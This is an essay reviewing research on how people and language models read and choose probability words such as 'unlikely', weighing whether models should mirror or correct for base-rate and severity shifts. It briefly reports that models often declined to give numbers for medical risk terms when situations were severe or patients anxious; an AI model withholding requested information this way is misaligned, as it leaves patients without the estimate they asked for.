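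In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues measured direction by asking people to choose a reason for a forecast. In an experiment with 481 UK residents, 97% of those who read that a flood was "unlikely" chose a reason why it might not happen, such as the area's distance from the river, compared with 20% of those who read that there was "a small possibility" of a flood. Yet "unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability (24% compared with 19%). Participants were also more likely to think that a scientist who used "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists.

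A phrase's direction, meaning whether it focuses on an event happening or not happening, can change what people do without changing the probability they infer. Juanchich and colleagues describe a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". An experimenter who looked only at evacuations might conclude that the two phrases conveyed different chances.

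Even low numerical probabilities tend to make people think about the event happening. Juanchich and colleagues found that a forecast of "10–33%" had much the same effect as "a small probability". "Unlikely (10–33%)" therefore combines a word that draws attention away from the event with a number that draws attention toward it. "A small probability (10–33%)" would avoid the conflict.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that people also hear advice in probability words. Participants imagined a financial adviser saying that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. They found the adviser who gave the number more credible when the stock rose anyway, but preferred the one who said "unlikely" when it fell. In a second experiment, words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly,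 while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts should give the forecast as a number and argue for their advice separately. A forecaster could then say that a hurricane has a 10% chance of reaching Boston and that people should prepare for it, without choosing a stronger probability word to make them listen.

Words also show that an estimate is imprecise, which is one reason experts prefer them. A single figure such as 20% can suggest a precision that nobody has. Wintle and colleagues report that analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit resisted numbers for this reason, but got used to them during a trial from 2004 to 2011 in which they wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)".

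A numerical range can express the imprecision directly. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC always pair its words with numbers and let authors narrow the range when the evidence is good enough. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for example, authors could write "likely (65–75%)". The narrower range would leave less room for base rates and severity to affect the reading, because the estimate of a reader who accepts it can't vary by more than 10 points.

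## How language models read and use probability words

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, interpret probability words when they summarize a doctor's letter and use them when they tell a patient that a side effect is "unlikely". Models learn these words mostly from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the base-rate and severity effects too. Most tests have measured only whether models attach the same numbers to the words as people do.

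### Words without context

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 11 probability expressions on 19 models, from small ones such as Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each prompt described an event only by one of the expressions and asked how probable it was, from 0 to 100. They sent each prompt to each model ten times and compared the answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz had collected.

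On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most of the others. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

The models may not have been wrong about "possible". The business students in Bonnefon and Villejoubert's experiment put "possibly" at 58% in neutral statements, so the models' 51% is well within the range of human results. The prompt also described 50 as a coin flip, and a model given no event may have defaulted to that number.

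Pairs of opposite terms show the upward shift more clearly. If "likely" means 80% and "unlikely" means 20%, the two add up to 100%. People's estimates for such pairs usually add up to less than 100%. The table converts the gaps that Petridis and colleagues report into sums.

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average rise per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, certain | 98% | 100% | 1 point |
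| Very unlikely, very likely | 93% | 96% | 1 point |
| Improbable, probable | 84% | 91% | 4 points |
| Unlikely, likely | 85% | 96% | 5 points |

A shift of 5 points is small compared with the disagreement between people, but it affects conversations in both directions. If a model takes "unlikely" to mean 25% and a person takes it to mean 20%, the model will overestimate the chance the person means, and the person will underestimate the chance the model means. The researchers tried only one wording of the instructions, so the size of the shift may depend on the prompt.

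Asking the models to explain their answers made each model more consistent with itself on most words, but increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange mistakes. When one small model, gpt-oss-20b, had to explain its answer for "almost certain", it estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing and answered 1%. Several of the larger models became less consistent about "possible", perhaps because they had learned more than one way people interpret the word.

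### From a number to a word and back

A model that reads words as people do may still use them differently when it speaks. Petridis and colleagues tested whether each model agreed with itself by asking for a word that described a number, such as 70, and then asking in a separate conversation what number the word stood for. If the model answered "likely" and then 75, the error was 5 points. Over $N$ trials, the average error is

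$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rvert$$

where $x_i$ is the original number and $\hat{x}_i$ is the one that comes back. Each model completed 150 of these round trips.

A model that ignored the word and always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. Even a perfectly consistent model would make some errors, because it has a limited number of words. If $k$ words divide the scale evenly, each covers $100/k$ points, and the average distance from the middle of that range is a quarter of its length, or $25/k$. GPT-5.4's error was 5.0 points, and it could hardly have been lower than $25/9\approx 2.8$, because the model gave only nine different numbers in the second step.

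GPT-5.5 had the smallest error, at 4.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 6.6 points. Four smaller models did worse than always answering 50. The researchers could not distinguish the answers of one of them, Mistral 7B, from random pairings of its own words and numbers.

A low error shows only that a model uses its words consistently. A model that called a 40% chance "unlikely" and read "unlikely" as 40% would have no error, although most people would take the word to mean about 20%. The prompts also didn't name an event, so a model could do well on this test and still use "unlikely" differently for hurricanes and snow flurries.

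### When a model knows whether a statement is true

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) put probability words into sentences about a named speaker, such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets." They asked 94 people and ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3, how probable the speaker thought the statement was. The question therefore measured how respondents read the word, not what they believed themselves.

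The main score for an answer was the percentage of people who had given the same number for that expression. Seven of the ten models scored higher than a typical person. This measure favored the models because their answers clustered around the most common human ones. A person who reads "likely" as 60% when most people say 70% scores lower without having misunderstood the word.

The researchers then used 60 general-knowledge statements, half of them true (such as that Mercury is the nearest planet to the Sun) and half false (such as that Mars is). If Maria calls one of these statements "likely", a listener has little reason to think that the probability she means depends on whether the statement is true. But the six models that had agreed best with people gave numbers that were, on average, 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones. People's numbers differed much less.

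The gap also depended heavily on the word. It was 49.5 points for "possible", compared with about 6 for "uncertain". If the 14 expressions in the test counted equally, "possible" alone would account for half of the average gap:

$$\frac{49.5}{14}\approx 3.5\text{ points}$$

The researchers found larger gaps when they used the full spread of answers a model might give instead of only its top choice: 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for an earlier ChatGPT model. In a further test with 400 statements about school science, nine of the ten models had gaps of 5.9 to 17.3 points. These figures aren't fully consistent with an average of 7.0, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

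The same problem can affect what a model writes. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two short texts in which scientists called a claim "probable" and asked it for headlines. When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible link". Many editors would approve of the second headline, but readers couldn't tell from it how sure the scientists in the text were.

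### How this differs from the base-rate effect

In both cases, the listener takes the same word to mean a higher probability when the statement already seems more likely. The very large gap for "possible" also fits the idea that a listener's expectations most affect how they interpret vague words.

The two cases differ in how much those expectations reveal about the speaker. A forecaster who calls October snow "probable" knows that snow is rare in October, so the base rate is good evidence of the forecaster's opinion. Someone who says it is "possible" that Mars is the nearest planet to the Sun obviously doesn't know the answer, so the truth is much weaker evidence of what they think.

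It is still some evidence, because people who are unsure of a fact lean toward the right answer more often than not. Suppose speakers use "possible" when they have a probability of 30%, 50% or 70% in mind. When the statement is true, 20% of those speakers are at 30%, 40% are at 50% and 40% are at 70%. When it is false, the first and last shares are reversed. The best readings of "possible" are then

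$$\text{true: } 0.2\times 30\%+0.4\times 50\%+0.4\times 70\%=54\%$$

$$\text{false: } 0.4\times 30\%+0.4\times 50\%+0.2\times 70\%=46\%$$

A careful listener's estimates for true and false statements could therefore differ by 8 points. A gap of 49.5 points would be reasonable only if speakers thought true statements were about 75% likely and false ones about 25% likely, yet called both "possible". People who knew the facts that well would probably use different words for the two. The models' own knowledge seems to have affected their estimates of what someone else believed.

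The result shows that asking about the speaker's opinion isn't enough to keep a model's own opinion out of the answer. It doesn't show how strong a base-rate effect these models would have. A model can be sure that Mercury is the nearest planet to the Sun but not whether it will snow next week, so it may mix less of its own opinion into an answer about snow.

Belem and colleagues note that their agreement score may miss differences due to severity and base rates, because it penalizes any departure from the most common human answer. They didn't expect such differences in their own neutral sentences, but another researcher might use the score to compare a common event with a rare one. Suppose the most common answer for "possible" in neutral sentences is 50%, but people read it as 45% for the common event and 25% for the rare one. Scored against the 50% answer, a model that matched people's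 readings would do badly on both events, while one that always answered 50% would get full marks.

### Other contexts and languages

Belem and colleagues describe a study by Maloney and colleagues (2024) that compared GPT-4 with people in a small set of contexts. GPT-4's numbers differed from people's about as much as people's differed from each other, or less.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They put 17 expressions into short contexts and compared the models' answers with Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of 123 people. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. For example, GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median.

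Both conclusions can be right. At least one person in ten in Kucharski's quiz was also 15 points or more below the median for "likely", so GPT-4's reading would not be unusual for an individual. That reading matters more in a model because it reaches everyone who uses the model. The survey also showed people the phrases on their own, while the models saw them in sentences, so some of the difference may come from the contexts.

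The language of the prompt affected the models' answers more for some phrases than for others. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same contexts in English and Chinese, and the median answers for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between the languages in both models. For "we doubt", they differed by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. One reason may be that a common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", which implies that something is likely rather than unlikely. For nearly all the phrases, the gender of the person in the sentence made no significant difference to either model's answers.

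Before base rates can affect how a model reads a probability word, the model needs some idea of how likely the event is. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' judgments of likelihood without using probability words. The study split 105 items from an existing test of everyday reasoning into 210 inferences, two per item. In one item from that test, a drought occurs in a region, and the two inferences are that the crops died and that the water became contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated how likely each inference was, from 0 to 100, and eight models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated each one 30 times.

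The models generally agreed with people about inferences that people considered very likely or very unlikely. But the models rarely gave ratings near the middle of the scale, and their ratings almost never varied as much as people's. A second group of people gave ratings close to the first group's, including near the middle, so the difference isn't just noise in the human answers.

This means that a model could combine a word with its expectations exactly as people do and still arrive at a different reading. Suppose people think an event has a 50% chance and a model puts it at 80%. If both give their own estimate 23% of the weight, as the weather forecasters seem to have done, the model will read the same word about 7 points higher:

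$$0.23\times(80\%-50\%)\approx 7\text{ points}$$

### Models as speakers

When a model answers a question, it has to estimate how likely the answer is to be right and choose how to express that estimate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, which argues that models should imitate some human habits in using probability words, tests how the social setting affects how models express uncertainty. The researchers asked six models from the generation of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku 250 trivia questions. The prompts gave the model a role, such as an employee trying to impress the boss or a suspect trying to satisfy an interrogator.

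In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both words and numbers. The questions were the same in both settings, so their difficulty can't explain the change.

The settings also affected how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. In the worst case, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its share of correct answers was 44 percentage points. For words, the researchers used Yule's $Y$, which compares hedges such as "maybe" with strong expressions such as "I'm sure":

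$$Y=\frac{\sqrt{ad}-\sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad}+\sqrt{bc}}$$

Here $a$ is the number of hedged wrong answers, $b$ the number of hedged right answers, $c$ the number of strongly worded wrong answers and $d$ the number of strongly worded right answers. If $a=16$, $b=4$, $c=9$ and $d=36$, then $Y=(24-6)/(24+6)=0.6$. A model that hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones would score 1. Across settings and models, scores ranged from 1 to below 0, which means that some models hedged right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones.

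These shifts resemble human politeness, because people also hedge more when talking to someone of higher status. But the experiment changed the listener and not the event, so it doesn't test the severity effect. It also concerns confidence in an answer to a trivia question, which has no base rate in the sense that a side effect does. In a second test, with 100 questions from each of several academic subjects, models' use of uncertainty expressions also varied by subject.

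A model's hedges can be a poor guide to its accuracy even when nobody assigns it a role. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of GPT-4o's probability expressions a value between 0 and 1, then adjusted the values until they predicted the correct answers as well as possible. On one set of science questions, "very likely" ended up at 0.355, compared with a human reading of 0.853.

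GPT-4o may have been overconfident on the questions where it used "very likely", so this result doesn't show that it uses the phrase to express a 36% chance. The values also look unreliable. "Likely" got 0, while "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all got exactly 0.355, which suggests there were too few examples to tell them apart.

A model's choice of words is easier to judge when the researcher supplies the probability. Tang and colleagues showed GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one. In one example, 12 of 20 heights were below 99, and the model had to describe the next height as "almost certainly", "likely" or "maybe" below 99, or choose one of two negative options. GPT-4 did better than chance with heights, scores and sounds. But it tended to keep the same word as the probability increased, so its words conveyed less than the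 data allowed.

### Tests with different stakes

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) is the closest test to Patt and Schrag's experiment with hurricanes and snow flurries. They simulated the output of a prediction program as 100 numbers scattered around a central probability, which ranged from 5% to 95%. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, then chose one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The same probabilities appeared in six contexts: floods, cancer and severe drug reactions (high stakes), gambling (medium stakes), and restaurant recommendations and northern lights sightings (low stakes).

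The main score measured how often a model used stronger terms for higher probabilities, with a penalty for leaving terms out. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, and the next best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. Context affected most models' scores, though GPT-5.4's hardly changed. Higher stakes didn't consistently raise or lower scores.

However, this score could miss the kind of shift that Patt and Schrag found. Suppose a model describes chances of 5%, 35% and 65% as "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "likely" for the northern lights, but as "unlikely", "about as likely as not" and "very likely" for a flood. It has exaggerated every flood risk, but it gets the same score in both contexts because its terms are in the right order in each.

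Context seems to have had little effect on which words GPT-5.4 chose, and the evidence for this goes beyond its score. The model used a single term for each central probability and chose the same term every time a prompt was repeated. Its choices differed from published expert definitions by only 8 percentage points on average, compared with 24 to 41 points for most of the other models. The contexts differed in both rarity and severity, so opposite effects could have canceled out, but this is unlikely to have happened at every probability.

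GPT-5.4 may be less consistent outside such a test, when it isn't given a list of terms to choose from. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* examined its advice to patients with a brain aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery that can burst. The model used 1.35 hedging words per 100 words when patients were anxious about treatment and 1.03 when they were anxious about the aneurysm bursting. Its replies were about 98 words long, so the difference is roughly one hedging word in every three replies. The count doesn't show whether the replies conveyed a different probability.

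Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) varied severity more directly in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what words such as "rare" and "likely" meant, using prompts written as if by patients. There were 800 prompts, according to *AI misrepresents medical risk terms* in Becker's Hospital Review. The models often declined to give a number, and did so more often when the medical situation was severe or the patient sounded anxious.

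When the models did give numbers, they were closer to ordinary people's readings than to medical definitions. According to VUMC News' *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026), the models on average took "rare" to mean up to 4% of people and "common" to mean up to 36%. The European medical definitions set these limits at 0.1% and 10%.

Declining to give a number is separate from the severity effect, but it can make the effect harder to measure because the only data on severe conditions come from the prompts and models that produced a number. It also leaves patients with only words when severity is most likely to affect how they interpret those words.

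### What remains untested

A search found no experiment that gave models the same probability word for two events differing only in base rate or only in severity, and none that varied either factor while asking models to choose the word. Early work could hardly have detected these effects. Sileo and Moens tested whether models preferred the right probability word to a wrong one, but the wrong word was always at least 40 percentage points away from the correct probability. By comparison, the forecasters' readings of "chance" differed by only 21 points between a sprained ankle and a severe reaction to a flu shot.

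A model could match people's average estimate for a probability word while ignoring the event it describes, or while shifting its estimate between events twice as much as people do. The tests without context can't distinguish these models. Similarly, stable averages across human studies don't rule out a base-rate effect.

How a model chooses probability words also doesn't show how it interprets them. GPT-5.4 chose nearly the same words for floods and the northern lights when it was given the probabilities. If a doctor's letter calls a complication "possible", the model has to infer what probability the doctor meant. It might rely on how common or serious the complication is, as people do. And when GPT-5.4 uses the same word for a 15% chance of a flood and a 15% chance of seeing the northern lights, readers may take the word to mean two different probabilities.

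## Whether a model should mirror the shifts or correct for them

A language model may have to work out what a person meant by a probability word, choose one for a person to read, or pass on someone else's forecast. Base rates and severity matter in all three cases, but the model should handle them differently in each.

### Reading a person's words

A doctor who writes in a letter that a complication is "possible" has at least a rough probability in mind, and a model that summarizes the letter should try to infer it. Doctors usually mean a lower probability when they call a rare complication "possible" than when they say the same of a common one, so a model that ignored the base rate would misread at least some of them.

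A model should aim to recover the probability the speaker intended, and let context change its reading only as far as the context is evidence of what the speaker meant. It shouldn't copy human readers exactly, because they may count the base rate twice and seem to allow for more tact than speakers actually use.

When an outcome is severe, the way a model should adjust its reading of a probability word depends on the speaker. If a forecaster tends to exaggerate, the model should take a strong word about a dangerous storm to mean a lower probability than it usually would. If a doctor tends to soften bad news, the model should take a weak word about a serious illness to mean a higher probability than usual. It should adjust only a little unless it knows the speaker's habits.

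The severity of the complication matters later, when someone decides how to respond. Suppose a clinic has a model rank patients for follow-up by multiplying the chance of a complication by the harm it would cause. If the model has already raised its estimate of the chance because the harm would be great, the ranking counts the harm twice, and patients with milder but more probable problems wait too long.

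In one task, predicting how people will understand a phrase, a model should reproduce human readings, mistakes included. A doctor might draft the sentence "a stroke is possible", meaning a 5% chance, and ask how patients will take it. The model should predict the probability patients will infer, which could be several times higher. It therefore needs separate estimates of what the writer meant and what readers will think the writer meant.

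### Copying speakers and predicting listeners

When a model writes, "mirroring" could mean either of two opposite policies. One is to copy human speakers, who tend to use stronger words for severe outcomes, as Patt and Schrag's students did for the hurricane. Speakers also seem to use stronger words for common events, such as malaria in Calcutta.

Alternatively, the model could compensate by predicting what human listeners will understand and choosing its words accordingly. Listeners tend to read a word as a higher probability when the event is common or severe, so the model would have to use weaker words for such events to convey the same chance, which looks like the reverse of how people talk.

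Harris and Corner's listeners took the same probability word to mean a higher probability when the event was severe. If a model also copied speakers by using stronger words for severe events, the two shifts would add together. Copying speakers would do no harm if listeners instead discounted strong words about severe events.

A developer who asks for "human-like" probability words therefore has to decide whether the model should follow speakers or their audience. Training on ordinary text probably favors speakers, because text records the words people chose but rarely how the audience understood them.

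### Four policies for one 15% risk

Suppose a model has calculated that a river has a 15% chance of flooding next week and has to tell the residents. There are four versions of this case, all with the same 15% chance, because the river either floods in most winters or has not flooded in living memory, and the water would reach either homes or an empty field.

A model could copy human speakers, compensate for listeners, keep to a fixed scale on which 15% is always "unlikely", or use that scale and add the number.

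To compare them, suppose that readers given no context understand "very unlikely" as 7%, "quite unlikely" as 10%, "unlikely" as 15%, "somewhat unlikely" as 23% and "possible" as 30%. The odds each phrase conveys to them double if the river often floods and halve if it rarely does. Danger to homes multiplies the odds by 1.2, and danger only to a field divides them by 1.2. The odds for homes are therefore 1.44 times those for a field, which is close to the factor of about 1.4 between insomnia and deafness.

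For example, when the river often floods and homes are at risk, these readers understand "unlikely" as

$$\frac{0.15}{0.85}\times 2\times 1.2\approx 0.42,\qquad \frac{0.42}{1+0.42}\approx 30\%$$

The table is based on the assumption that human speakers shift their words as strongly as listeners shift their interpretations. The last column uses a weighting from the experiment with "very common, 40 out of 100". The average answer in that experiment is consistent with readers giving 61% of the weight to the number and 39% to the words.

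| Flood | Copy speakers | Compensate | Fixed scale | Fixed word and number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, homes | "possible": 51% | "very unlikely": 15% | "unlikely": 30% | "unlikely (15%)": 21% |
| Common, field | "somewhat unlikely": 33% | "quite unlikely": 16% | "unlikely": 23% | "unlikely (15%)": 18% |
| Rare, homes | "quite unlikely": 6% | "somewhat unlikely": 15% | "unlikely": 10% | "unlikely (15%)": 13% |
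| Rare, field | "very unlikely": 3% | "possible": 15% | "unlikely": 7% | "unlikely (15%)": 12% |

If a model copies the way speakers shift their probability words, readers' interpretations of the same probability range from 3% to 51%. A fixed scale removes the variation that comes from speakers but not the variation that comes from listeners. Adding the number to the word narrows the spread from 23 points to 9, and readers who relied on the number alone would all answer 15%.

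Compensation does best in the table because the model is given the readers' exact habits, information no real model has. It also produces wording that looks odd, calling a harmless flood on a river that never floods "possible" and a dangerous flood on a river that often floods "very unlikely".

The result for a rare flood that threatens homes depends heavily on whether severity or rarity influences speakers more. Severity may have outweighed rarity for Patt and Schrag's students. A model that copied such speakers might call this flood "somewhat unlikely", and readers would take that to mean 15%. The model would be right only because two errors happened to cancel out.

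### The argument for following usage

The main argument for letting words vary with context has four steps:

1. What a word means in a conversation is what a competent listener takes from it there.
2. An honest speaker tries to leave the listener with a true belief.
3. Listeners take "unlikely" to mean different probabilities for different events.
4. So an honest speaker who wants to convey 15% should use different words for different events.

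The first step of the argument can be disputed, because some of the shift is a mistake. If a patient takes a doctor's "likely" to mean 14% because he counted the base rate twice, the word did not mean 14%. But the argument hardly needs this step. A speaker who knows that a listener will misunderstand a word has a reason to choose another, whoever is at fault, just as a visitor to Britain has a reason to say "trousers" instead of "pants".

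The evidence is too weak to support the third step. To act on it, a speaker has to know how large the shift is for this event and this listener, not just that one exists. For a rare, severe event, the speaker doesn't even know the direction of the shift, because rarity lowers the probability a listener takes the word to mean and severity probably raises it.

The conclusion also supports compensating for the shifts rather than copying them. To justify copying, one would also have to assume that speakers and listeners share a convention in which a word describes both how probable an outcome is and how worrying it is. Patt and Schrag believe that people use the words this way, to describe risk, by which Patt and Schrag mean a combination of probability and consequence.

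Even if that convention exists, it is a poor one for making decisions. A resident told that a flood is a "medium likelihood" can't tell whether the chance is 40%, or only 10% but with terrible damage if it happens. The resident needs to know which, because a 10% chance of losing a house may justify buying insurance but not moving out, while a 40% chance of a wet field may not justify any precautions.

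### Anthropomimetic uncertainty

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* makes a broader case for following human usage. The term in its title means basing the way a model expresses uncertainty on the norms of human communication. The paper argues that people tend to treat chatbots as human and expect them to communicate as humans do. If some of this is inevitable, models should imitate human habits well enough to avoid misleading people. The paper does not recommend making models seem more human for its own sake.

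The base-rate and severity effects are among the human habits that the paper describes, but the paper also says that a model should use similar expressions for similarly likely events. In the river example, a model can't do this and also imitate people, because people use four different phrases for one probability.

Part of the conflict comes from treating "people" as a single speaker. The paper's case for consistency rests on research showing that individuals use a fairly stable vocabulary, even though they differ from one another. A model could imitate that stability without imitating people's shifts in wording from one event to the next. This seems the better reading of the paper's case, because the inconsistency that worries the researchers is the kind their own tests found, where models expressed their confidence differently to a monarch than in a neutral setting.

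The paper also recommends adapting to the individual user, partly because people differ in their tolerance for risk and act differently on the same hedged answer. This mixes up differences in how people understand a word with differences in how much risk they accept. If one resident understands "unlikely" as 10% and another understands it as 30%, using different words can give both the same accurate belief. If both understand it as 15% but one is more willing to gamble, they already have the same accurate belief, and using different words would make at least one of them wrong. The model can tailor its advice to a person's tolerance for risk, but the probability it conveys should stay the same.

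The expectations people bring from human conversation may also be easier to change than to accommodate. If a chatbot told users that it never softens a probability out of tact, and kept to that, they would have less reason to adjust how they interpret its words.

### The argument for constant words

The case for using the same word for the same probability has several parts, and they are not equally strong.

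When readers compare risks, a model can avoid misleading them by using the same phrase for equal probabilities. For example, a patient may be choosing between two drugs. The first has a 15% chance of causing a headache, which is common and mild, and the second has a 15% chance of causing a seizure, which is rare and severe. A model that corrects for the shifts might call the headache "quite unlikely" and the seizure "somewhat unlikely". Each phrase might convey 15% by itself, but a patient who sees them side by side will reasonably conclude that the seizure is more probable.

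Using the same word for two equally likely conditions does not guarantee that the patient will see the chances as equal, though. Bonnefon and Villejoubert's participants each estimated the probability conveyed by "possibly" for both insomnia and deafness, and on average they still gave deafness the higher probability. Using the same word mainly helps readers who know that the writer always uses it for the same range of probabilities.

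Giving each probability word a fixed meaning also makes a model easier to audit. If "unlikely" always means 10–20%, anyone can collect a few thousand events that the model called "unlikely" and check whether 10–20% of them happened. With the compensating model, an auditor would find that floods it called "possible" happened as often as floods it called "very unlikely", and might conclude that its words were worthless. To interpret the words, the auditor would need to know the base rate and severity that the model assumed in each case.

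A developer could partly solve this by recording the intended probability along with each word. The developer could then check the forecasts, but residents who keep only the messages still couldn't. A model with a fixed scale could also pass an audit by using "unlikely" for the right events, even if half its readers misunderstand the word.

Third, one text often has many readers. A flood warning goes to people who have lived by the river for forty years and to people who moved in last week. The two groups have different ideas of how often it floods, so no single probability word can correct for both.

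Finally, a model that adjusts its words for severity has to decide how bad each outcome is. Losing the sense of smell may end a chef's career but only be a nuisance to an accountant. For people who consider insomnia worse than deafness, a correction that assumed the opposite would shift the wording in the wrong direction. If the model uses the same word for a given probability regardless of severity, readers decide for themselves what to worry about, and they can see and easily change that judgment. They can't see the model's judgment when it is built into the choice of a word.

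A fixed scale also involves such judgments. Whoever draws it up has to decide where "unlikely" ends, and a boundary at 33% groups together risks that many patients would want to tell apart. But they make that decision once and publish it, so anyone can object to it.

### When listeners differ

Differences between listeners make it hard to correct for a shift even when its average size is well known. For example, the average shift between insomnia and deafness was 8 points, but the roughly 46% of participants who suspected tact only for deafness seem to have raised their readings by about 17 points, while most of the others hardly changed theirs.

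Suppose a model corrects for the average by choosing a word that everyone reads as 8 points lower, and suppose that the readings without a shift were accurate. People who shift by 17 points are now 9 points too high, and people who don't shift are 8 points too low. The average size of the error changes from

$$0.46\times 17+0.54\times 0\approx 7.8\text{ points}$$

to

$$0.46\times 9+0.54\times 8\approx 8.5\text{ points}$$

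The model's correction removes the overall tendency to guess too high and the largest errors, but the typical reader is no better informed. It also introduces errors for more than half of the readers, who had guessed correctly without it.

Their new error is also in the more dangerous direction. In the river example, the compensating model calls the flood most likely to alarm people "very unlikely". A resident who doesn't shift takes this to mean 7%, less than half the true chance of 15%. If a barrier costs £1,000 and would prevent £10,000 of damage, it is worth buying when the chance of a flood is above 10%. This resident will not buy it, although the expected damage is £1,500. Under the fixed scale, the same resident would read "unlikely" as 15% and buy the barrier.

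Defenders of compensation could reply that a fixed scale also misleads people, and in the table it does. Residents who shift read "unlikely" as 10% when a rare flood threatens homes, which is too low and leaves them undecided about the barrier. But they can correct that error by looking up "unlikely" on a published scale. If a model instead chooses "very unlikely" by privately guessing how they will react, no table could tell them what it means.

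Correcting for the shifts makes more sense when the model knows how a particular listener interprets probability words. If a patient has told the model in earlier conversations that "possible" sounds to them like better than even, the model has a good reason to avoid the word for a 15% risk, and an even better reason to give the number.

### When listeners learn

People who use the same model every day may learn how it uses probability words. Schuster and Degen found that listeners changed how they interpreted a cautious or confident speaker after a short time. This learning affects the policies of mirroring the shifts and correcting for them differently.

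If a model uses a fixed scale, readers can learn from experience what its words mean. A resident who notices that floods follow about 15% of the messages that call them "unlikely" has learned what the word means for every river. The shifts that distorted the resident's reading of the first few messages should then shrink without any change to the model.

If a model compensates for the shifts, the correction it needs changes as people learn how it uses words. Suppose it calls a dangerous flood with a 15% chance "very unlikely" because it expects residents to adjust for severity and base rates. If they discover that the model is neither polite nor alarmist and stop adjusting, the phrase will sound like a 7% chance. The model could switch to "unlikely", but residents who had memorized "very unlikely" as its phrase for a 15% flood would then think the risk had gone up. New residents would still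 need the old correction.

If a model copied how speakers use probability words, listeners could learn to discount strong words about dangerous events, reaching something like the balance that Patt and Schrag described. But they would need to learn a different discount for each kind of event, and they would misjudge the probability of any kind they hadn't seen before.

How much this matters depends on how much feedback people get. Someone who checks the weather forecast every morning gets plenty, but someone who asks once about the risks of an operation can learn almost nothing from the one outcome about what "unlikely" meant.

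### Strong words as a way of persuading

Some people would defend using stronger probability words for severe outcomes as a precaution. If residents tend to ignore flood warnings, calling a 15% chance "possible" or even "likely" might get them to move their valuables upstairs.

Public agencies have tried this. Patt and Schrag describe the political scientist William Leiss's account of risk communication, which has three stages. At first, experts simply stated their best estimates. By the 1980s they had found that people overreacted to some risks and underreacted to others, so communicators turned to what Patt and Schrag call "salesmanship" and tried to get people to act in particular ways. The public often came to resent the communicators. In the third stage, experts paid more attention to involving the public in decisions.

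The same thing could happen with a model, and the damage would be wider because one model advises so many people. In the table, the residents who heard that a flood was "possible" put the chance at 51%, but the actual chance is 15%. After a few winters they would have good reason to ignore the warnings. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites similar research, in which confident speakers persuaded people at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong. Hedged statements kept people's trust better.

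Exaggeration also distorts the decision it is meant to improve. Residents will already take more precautions against a flood that would reach their homes. If the model has made the flood sound more likely because of the damage it would do, residents count that damage twice.

Compensating aims to give the reader an accurate belief about the probability, whereas salesmanship aims to get the reader to act. Compensating can still look like manipulation, because the model also picks a word for its effect on the reader. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the word would still serve its purpose if the model explained its choice. Residents who learned that the model had said "very unlikely" to convey 15% would know that the chance was 15%, as the model intended. But if it had said "likely" to make them move the furniture, they would know that they had been pressured, and the word would stop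 working.

When a model advises people to prepare, it can give that advice separately from the probability, as Collins and Mandel suggest experts should. The reader can then accept the estimate and reject the advice, or ask for the reasons behind either.

### Adding a number

A model can meet most of these objections by always using the same word for the same probability and giving the number beside it. The number lets readers compare risks, even if they don't know what probability each word stands for, and lets outsiders check the forecasts. It doesn't indicate how worried readers should be. Adding it reduces the shifts without requiring the model to predict how each reader will interpret the word, although context can still affect how likely a 15% risk feels.

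The main argument against stating a number is that the model may not have one worth stating. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* warns that models do not know the actual likelihood of an event, so users may treat their percentages as more authoritative than they are. Some listeners also have trouble with numbers. The paper suggests that vaguer words might be better when precision isn't essential.

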